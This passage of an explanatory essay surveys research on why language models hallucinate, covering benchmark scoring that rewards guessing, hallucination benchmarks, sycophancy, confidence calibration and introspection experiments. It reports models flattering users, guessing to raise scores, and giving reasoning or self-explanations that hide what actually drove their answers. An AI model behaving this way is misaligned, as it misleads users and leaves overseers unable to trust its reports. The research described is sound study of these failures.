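Missing facts are only one source of error. Kalai and colleagues address the others by comparing the task of writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The generation error, err, is the total probability that a model assigns to statements in E.

The classification error, c, comes from an imaginary test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training texts, and half are errors drawn evenly from E. The model's own probabilities decide its answers: any statement with a probability above 1/|E| counts as "valid", and any other as "error", where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items that end up in the wrong class is c. Kalai and colleagues prove that

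err ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it classes as valid and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

Edda Varnholt has one true birthday, which leaves 364 false dates. If a model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes them all as errors. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half of the test, so c is 1/2. Since it classes nothing as valid, δ is zero. The generation error must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

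Now suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80 people out of 100 and has a flat distribution for the other 20. It misclassifies only the true dates of those 20 people, which make up a tenth of the test. So c is 10%, and the generation error must be at least 19.7%. This minimum is about twice the classification error because a model that lacks the facts can reject every date and still get half the items right, but when it has to write a date, it is almost always wrong.

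Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it classes as valid, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty that pretraining minimises. Training usually makes such easy improvements. Kalai and colleagues' result doesn't depend on the model producing one token at a time, so it weakens the argument that models invent things because they generate text this way. The researchers also point out that people, too, speak one word at a time.

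Models can also fail the imaginary test when the training texts do contain the information. The simple models of the 1980s predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" more than half the time on average. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, probably in part because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its intermediate reasoning, correctly counts one. Better model design can eliminate errors like these, but it can't supply a birthday that is missing from the training texts.

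### How grading rewards a guess

According to Kalai and colleagues, models keep guessing after post-training largely because of how developers grade them. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it some credit, but possibly less than it gives a passable answer that contains a made-up claim. So guessing usually improves a model's score, as in the earlier birthday example.

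Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p)k

This is above zero only if p/(1 − p) is greater than k. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the grader should therefore set k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.)

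| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a birthday guess (p = 1/365) | Expected score at p = 80% | Expected score of "Canberra" (p = 97%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −1.00 | 0.70 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the threshold is 0.75 and abstain when it is 0.9. It should answer "Canberra" at every threshold in the table, but guessing the birthday improves its expected score only when wrong answers carry no penalty. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to include the threshold so that models can adjust to it. They also want the most popular benchmarks to adopt the penalties, because a separate hallucination test would have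 little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing.

The derivation shows what a model would do if it maximised its score, but not how much benchmarks contribute to invention in real models, since other parts of post-training could have the same effect. DeVilling, for example, blamed raters who prefer confident answers. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 suggest that post-training changes something relevant, because the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions but matched it less well after reinforcement learning.

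### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to several researchers and a 2024 *Scientific American* article headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Their counterexample is a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, though its use would be limited.

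Their formula allows for this. Suppose a model says "I don't know" whenever anyone asks for Edda Varnholt's birthday. It gives the true date no probability, so it fails half of the imaginary test and c is 1/2. But it gives all its probability to a reply that the training texts hardly ever contain, so δ is about 1. There are now two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know", so the minimum error is 1 − 2/364 − 1. This is below zero, so the model need not make any errors.

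In the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, "calibrated" describes how closely a model's output resembles ordinary text. A chatbot that admits ignorance is less calibrated in this sense, but its stated confidence may match its accuracy very well. Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

Weaker versions of the claim are true. Any model that gives every string of text some probability will eventually produce a falsehood, though this might happen only once in a billion answers. No computer can answer every question correctly, because some would take too long to work out, such as what a well-encrypted message says, but "I don't know" is a valid answer to those. Kalai and colleagues also cite theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce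 the full range of valid text.

A model that abstains more often makes fewer errors but also withholds some correct answers. How many it has to withhold depends on whether its internal states distinguish what it has learned from what it is guessing.

The theorems set a minimum on errors about facts that the training texts rarely or never state, so they give little support to the claim that models confabulate everything. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear often, such as the capital of Australia. They make the same point about academic references, since most papers appear in many bibliographies, indexes and CVs. Chatbots were notorious for inventing references in 2023, and Kalai and Vempala suggested that other training methods might stop this.

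### How often current models are wrong

One widely used benchmark already takes points off for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, contains 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and an abstention scores 0, so answering improves a model's expected score only above a confidence threshold of 0.5. When the benchmark was released in November, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best model scored only slightly above zero on a scale from −100 to 100.

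Artificial Analysis revised its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting had the highest score on the new version, *v1.1*. It answered about 79% of the questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67.

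Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part. For Claude Fable 5.2, these figures imply a rate of 12/21, or about 57%. The share of its answers that were wrong is much lower, at about 13%, because it gave at most 91 answers per 100 questions and 12 of them were wrong. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the number of questions per 100 that the model did not get right gives its errors per 100 questions.

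The lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. At that rate, a model that got half the questions right would make only 2 errors per 100 questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came next at 8%, presumably by declining most questions, since a model of that size can't store many obscure facts. In November 2025 the lowest rate was between 26% and 28%. The questions have changed since then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a rate of 4% on hard questions is strong evidence that developers can train models not to guess. Still, a model can lead the table while guessing on most of the questions it can't answer, as Claude Fable 5.2 did.

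Models do much worse when they have to write long answers and cite sources. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested them in February on 500 questions from a set of 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging system then looked up the source, read it in full where possible, and counted the claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or did not support it.

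| Share of hallucinated claims or responses | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the four subjects | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Research questions: wrong source | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Research questions: source does not support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Web search nearly eliminated wrong sources, but models still often credited a real paper with something it doesn't say. In one case, a model cited a real paper correctly but said that its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. This explanation fits the theorems about rare facts. But Claude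 Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with search in programming, as did GPT-5.2-thinking in law.

Errors became more common in later turns, except in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The models generated each new answer from the conversation so far, including their own mistakes. Similarly, when Henry was asked about his four children, he added an adoption to the four-month marriage he had invented.

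These rates can't be compared directly with the 12 errors per 100 on AA-Omniscience. Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and counted a true claim as hallucinated if its source didn't support it. They also told every model to give citations, so models without web search had to produce them from memory. The judging system's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human annotators about 88% of the time. Both developers have since released stronger models.

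Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure but real and others made up. The models abstained more often on the made-up items and invented more about the real ones. The researchers think this is because real items, unlike made-up ones, leave some traces in the training texts, enough for a model to attempt a guess. If so, a model is most likely to invent a birthday for Edda Varnholt when the training texts mention her a few times.

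Chatbots do better on everyday questions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, every day for ten weeks in 2026. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers to many questions were accurate, and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. But some chatbots gave outdated figures as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Few of these errors look like confabulation. An outdated figure was once correct and has a traceable source, like the answer "Nur-Sultan" from a model trained before Kazakhstan's capital became Astana again in 2022.

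### Fewer invented references, but more flattery

Published error rates go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each result and called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Of the findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

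Early findings about invented references are out of date. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do. This improvement is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's analysis, since references appear often enough in training data for a model to learn them. Hallucinations about niche subjects have become less common but have not disappeared, and models still invent names of software packages.

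The improvement is not yet visible in the scientific literature. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Many of the people who wrote those papers probably used older models than the most recent ones in Queen and Zou's study. Even models that rarely invent references can produce many false ones when enough people write with them and don't check the results.

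Queen and Zou also found that newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them. This removes much of the evidence for Humble Knowledge's argument that models lack beliefs because they back down so easily. The change also makes chatbots somewhat more like confabulating patients, who resist correction, although keeping a correct answer is not a sign of confabulation.

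However, models now adjust their praise to what a user says they like even more than they did in the original experiment. This doesn't show a general rise in flattery, since 6 of the 11 findings about flattery and deception that Queen and Zou tested no longer hold. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies, in which another model counted the considerations each answer gave for and against what the user was already inclined to do. Every model gave more in favour than against, but newer models were no more one-sided than older ones.

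Invented references have declined and flattery has not, perhaps partly because a program can check whether a paper exists, so developers can penalise a model for inventing one. No such check exists for excessive praise, and training on human ratings will continue to encourage it as long as raters enjoy it.

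## Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it makes up

A confabulating patient like Henry doesn't notice the gap he is filling. A model that invents a birthday for Edda Varnholt is in the same condition if nothing in its internal states marks the date as a guess. Quattrociocchi and colleagues predict that nothing does. To test this, researchers have to measure a model's internal states as well as its words, because those states could mark the date as a guess even if the model's answer doesn't show it.

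### Stated confidence and right answers

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic had models answer questions and then asked them whether each answer was true. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to "True", which they called P(True). They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that the model knew the answer, called P(IK). Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but their P(IK) estimates were less well calibrated on kinds of question their training hadn't covered. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) concludes from this work only that models can "sometimes" evaluate their own answers.

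A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gets 80% of questions right and always claims to be 80% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help us decide which answers to doubt. Researchers often measure this ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always says 80%, and 1 for a model that is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. In the earlier example, one internal state was behind three quarters of the model's answers, and 95% of those answers and 35% of the rest were right. Using that state as the confidence score gives an AUROC of about 0.85.

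Small models do badly when asked how sure they are. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chatbots with 3 to 9 billion parameters give nearly full confidence ratings more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of the probabilities behind an answer separates right from wrong substantially better than these ratings do. The paper also cites research finding that a model's internal states encode the likelihood of being right and the confidence it will state along perpendicular directions, so either can change without the other. This is evidence that models have an internal signal of uncertainty, though it may reflect only how common an answer is. It also suggests that a small model's stated confidence is a poor guide to that signal.

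Larger models do better, but unevenly. In July 2026 *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average of

(c − o)²

where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and honestly claims 25% confidence scores about 0.19. A model that gets 70% right but always claims to be certain scores 0.30. Several of the models did worse than a baseline of well-calibrated random guessing, despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models beat the human tester. One person is a weak standard, however, and a model can also improve its Brier score just by getting more questions right.

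### Asking the same question ten times

Another method ignores what a model says about its confidence and looks at how much its answers vary. Lorenz Kuhn and co-authors proposed measuring this with semantic entropy in 2023, and in 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and co-authors developed it into a test for confabulation. A tester samples several answers to a question and groups together those that mean the same thing, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. Two answers belong in a group if each implies the other, which a second model can check. The tester then computes

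H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the share of the answers in group g. If all ten answers say Canberra, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If four answers give one date, three give another and three give a third, it is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09. Ten draws from an even spread of birthdays will all differ about 88% of the time, which gives the highest possible value for ten answers, 2.30.

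Farquhar and co-authors use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. By this definition "March 12" is a confabulation, but an error a model repeats every time is not. A model that learned from texts written between 2019 and 2022 may give Kazakhstan's capital as "Nur-Sultan" ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy of its answers would be 0, as it is for Canberra, so the method would miss the error. The method can also raise false alarms when a question has many right answers, such as a request to name any Australian city.

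Semantic entropy shows that an outsider can often detect a model's guess by asking the same question again. Someone who asked Henry about his marriage on ten different days might detect his guesses the same way, without Henry noticing anything. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it registers its own ignorance on a single attempt.

### How a familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

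Researchers often do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an internal state into a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as a particular city or an apology. In 2025 Javier Ferrando and co-authors used the method on Google's Gemma 2 and found features that respond to names the model recognises. These features suppress refusals, according to Kazei's summary of the result in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). Anthropic found the same arrangement in a 2025 study of the circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

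When a user asks Claude a question, features that lead to a reply such as "I can't answer that" are active by default. If the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress these refusal features, and Claude names his sport. The made-up name Michael Batkin leaves the refusal features active, so Claude replies that it doesn't know. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the features for known names during a question about Batkin, Claude answered that he played chess.

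The circuit can misfire without anyone interfering. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model apparently had no paper of his to supply, so it produced a plausible one. This would also explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested invented more about obscure real artworks and papers than about made-up ones.

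The circuit is therefore a crude signal of what the model knows, because it responds to whether a name is familiar and not to whether the model has the particular fact. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people's judgments of their own memory can also rest on familiarity instead of on access to the memory itself. When the circuit misfires, the error fits the definition of confabulation better than most errors do, because the mechanism that should have flagged the gap in the model's knowledge failed to do so.

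### Models that answer by default

Kazei's study of November 2026 found the opposite default in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The test had 784 questions, some about well-known facts, some about obscure facts that were probably in the training texts, and some about events after training ended. The model got 30% right and 51% wrong, and declined to answer 19%. The 147 questions it declined were all about recent events, and nearly all named a year. It never declined an obscure older question, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner for the 1968 Oscars. The model seems to decline when a question mentions a recent date, rather than when it doesn't know the answer.

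Kazei also trained probes on the model's internal state just before its first word. Earlier studies had reported that such probes can predict whether an answer will be right with 80% to 90% accuracy, but a probe could do well by picking up clues in the question, such as a recent year. Kazei therefore compared each probe with the best prediction from features of the question alone. The probe was better at predicting whether the model would refuse or confabulate, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. It added about 3 points or less in predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B's answer would be right, which is within the noise.

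Next, Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's internal state toward refusal before it answered. A moderate push made 97% of formerly wrong answers open with words typical of its refusals, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% became refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state had about the same effect. The strongest push away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of the correct answers correct. So the refusal direction controls how a reply begins and has little to do with whether the model has the fact.

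A search through 32,768 features of Qwen3-1.7B's internal states found one that produces the opening of a refusal, but none that marks a confabulation. The search therefore found no sign inside the model that it was making up an answer, which would match confabulation in patients, who are unaware that they are making things up. However, the features captured only about half of the variation in the internal states, so the search could have missed a signal.

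Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. On a standard set of factual questions, a probe of its internal states predicted which answers would be right 24.9 points better than the wording of the questions did, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. A version of Qwen larger than this Llama did little better than the small one, so size doesn't explain the difference. But Llama 3's post-training included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Kazei's comparison covers only a few models and can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that whether a model detects that it can't answer a question depends partly on whether its developers trained it to.

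### Facts that a model holds but doesn't state

A model's internal states may also contain a right answer that it never gives. In 2025 Zorik Gekhman and co-authors measured a model's knowledge by how often it ranks a right answer to a question above a wrong one. They compared rankings based on the model's outputs, such as the probability it assigns each answer, with rankings by a probe trained on its internal states. By this measure, the models held on average 40% more knowledge internally than they expressed. For some questions, the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

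This is the reverse of confabulation, since the information is in the model but missing from the output. It is also a case where checking is easier than writing, as in Kalai and colleagues' proof. A probe shows only that someone who reads the internal states can get the information, and the model may have no way of using it. Qwen3-1.7B, at least, doesn't seem to have much knowledge of this sort when it refuses to answer, since pushing it to answer didn't produce mostly correct answers.

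### "I know" and "I believe"

To tell a user what it knows, a chatbot must also handle words like "know" and "believe" correctly. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on this. In one task the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes, whether or not X is true. The models got 92.1% of these questions right when X was true but only 54.4% when it was false. Suzgun and co-authors expanded the study to 24 models and 13,000 questions in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Science Media Centre Spain's summary, the newest models judged whether claims were true with over 90% accuracy but still had difficulty recognising users' false beliefs.

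The failure depends heavily on wording, as Nguyen and Salim (2026) found in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave ten open models the same task with 18 different phrases. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", it reversed to −14 points. They suspected that models were checking the claim instead of answering the question. In 43% of a sample of written reasoning passages, the models mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, they answered correctly in 25% of those passages, compared with 76% of the others.

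To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it.

| Accuracy on false claims | No instruction | Told to check the facts | Told not to check the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
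| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

A single sentence corrected much of the failure, so the models could do the task but tended to do a different one. The result is therefore only weak evidence that they lack a concept of belief. A model that denies someone's belief because the claim is false must have distinguished the false claim from a true one. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the most capable commercial models, which may behave differently.

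A harder test comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed in the 1940s that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, since it often rains without a person knowing, but someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. In October 2026, *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues) tested whether 12 models recognize this absurdity. The models generally judged such sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. They also distinguished asserting from reading aloud. When a speaker read the first half from a worksheet and added the second as her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 points, or 53 when the models reasoned first.

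Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgments by thinking about the speaker. A listener who does so works backwards from what a speaker would say in each situation:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

In one scenario, engineers have shown Robin that a glass walkway is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, rather than "It is safe, but I don't believe that," a sentence that is an example of Moore's paradox. Yet when given that sentence, many of them judged the same situation to be a likely reason for someone to say it. Reasoning made these mismatches between prediction and interpretation more common, even though Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that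 the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

If that is right, a chatbot could recognise that other speakers should believe what they assert, yet not apply that rule to its own statement about Edda Varnholt. But the experiment was about Robin, and it didn't test whether the models assert only what their own internal states support.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

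People can often say how they arrived at an answer they know, but models are worse at this. In the same 2025 circuit study, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another computed only its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

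Claude's training texts contain many explanations of carrying, but they can't describe the method the network developed for itself. So Claude gave a reasonable theory of how someone would add the numbers, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did when explaining why someone would choose a pair of stockings. The sum was correct, and the explanation would be a valid proof of it. The explanation was false only as a report of what had happened inside the network, so the case is evidence about Claude's self-knowledge rather than its arithmetic.

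*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains why a model can make up an explanation for its own answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the network runs again on a text that now includes the answer. This new computation is not guaranteed to use the internal states that led to the answer. It may instead produce a plausible story from the answer alone, as the speaking half of a split-brain patient's brain does.

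There is more reason to trust reasoning that a model writes before it answers, since the answer depends on it, but this reasoning can still omit factors that influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and co-authors in which the correct option always came first in the prompt's examples. Models followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their choices. In a 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. When the hints changed the answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

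*What Would Falsify It?* points out that a model that never mentions a hint may have produced its explanation without using the hint, or may have used it without naming it. The transcript would be the same either way, so an omission is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only an experiment on the model's internal states could distinguish the two cases.

Fluent self-criticism isn't a sign of insight either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models judge which of several answers a teenager had written, then told them when they were wrong and asked for an explanation. In 68 of its 114 explanations, one model admitted to stereotyping, such as taking enthusiasm for sports as a sign of youth. The stereotype also affected that model's judgments the most. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as reports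 of how the model reached its judgment.

### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, chose what was in the internal states of Claude models at Anthropic and then tested whether they noticed, which the researchers in the cases above could not do. To obtain a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's internal states as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its internal states for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its internal states on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

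Lindsey counts a model's report about its internal state as introspection only if it meets three conditions besides accuracy. The report must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This resembles Nozick's tracking, with an internal state in place of an outside fact. The model must not have worked out its state by reading its own output, so a trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it named the word. The model must also represent the state as its own, and Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for this.

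Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, passed about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models reported one. Guessing can't explain the 20% success rate, because a model that guessed would also have reported injections that never took place. On the other trials, Opus 4.1 usually noticed nothing. In one case where the injected word was "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm". When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

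In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into Claude's internal states from before the word, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that Claude checks its earlier states to decide whether it meant to say something. It also means that an experimenter can make Claude sincerely claim an intention it never formed, which resembles confabulation.

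### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Follow-up studies in 2026 have mostly narrowed Lindsey's result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 words. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on where in the network they injected the word, but named the right word in at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the injected word was, and "apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess.

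Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, a mixture of self-knowledge and confabulation that they compare to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. A general tendency to say yes may explain some of the apparent detection, but not all of it. With an injection in place, Qwen also said in 29% of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts.

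*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection of injected thoughts to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B that resembles the one for familiar names. By default, "gate" features make the model deny that it detects a thought. Features in earlier layers respond to the injection and suppress the gates. The ability appears only in post-training and seems to come from training on pairs of better and worse responses. The base model reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there were any. Post-training apparently also taught the model to deny having thoughts, since removing its general tendency to refuse raised correct detection from 11% to 64%, while false reports rose from zero to 7%.

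Singh and colleagues question whether the models are detecting anything about themselves. They added trials in which they left the model's internal states alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell prompt manipulation from injection. The models may be reacting to anything out of the ordinary. Singh and colleagues conclude only that passing the original test doesn't show that models can introspect.

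Smaller models fail even the simpler test. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Yet in the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the changes, a probe of the same internal states detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated less confidence in it after a real change, with an AUROC of 0.647. These models' internal states contained the information, but their answers mostly didn't reflect it, as with the small chatbots that claim to be certain of everything.

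The instructions in the prompt also affect the results, and the effect differs between models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), accurate information about how introspection might work raised one 32-billion-parameter model's detection rate to 39.9%. Similar information lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. This makes it hard to say how much any one model can introspect.

Anthropic has since found a division inside Claude that may explain some of the unevenness. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can describe when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to describe its other internal patterns. If the steps it uses for addition are among those, Claude could report some of its states accurately and still have to make up an account of how it adds.

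In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (December 2026) reproduced many of the injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, including the habit of denying mental states, which many chatbots learn in training. The models most likely to be able to introspect are commercial ones whose internal states outsiders can't alter. Shiller argues that researchers at the companies that make these models now have to show that they differ from open models.

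## Testing whether a model's answers follow the facts

Nozick held that a belief tracks the truth if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Philosophers call the first condition sensitivity and the second adherence. To test a model's adherence, we can leave the fact alone, vary the wording of the question, the conversation or the pressure from the user, and see whether the model still answers correctly. Testing sensitivity means changing the fact to see whether the answer changes too. Researchers can't change a fact such as which city is Australia's capital, so they alter the model or its training texts instead, which makes the results harder to interpret.

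### Rewording and reversing the question

Rewording a question makes little difference to current models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using both the article's wording and more natural wording, and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons.

Language models used to answer much less accurately when a question was reversed. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. The example of Tom Cruise's mother, which Cappelen and Dever borrowed, comes from the same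 paper. GPT-4 answered only 33% of the reversed questions correctly, even though they covered only parents it had already named correctly.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the asymmetry to how models learn. Training on "A is B" rewards a network for predicting B from text that contains A, but doesn't directly reward it for predicting A from B. Models can easily do the logic, since they can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that a diffusion language model, which learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides, showed no reversal curse at any amount of training data.

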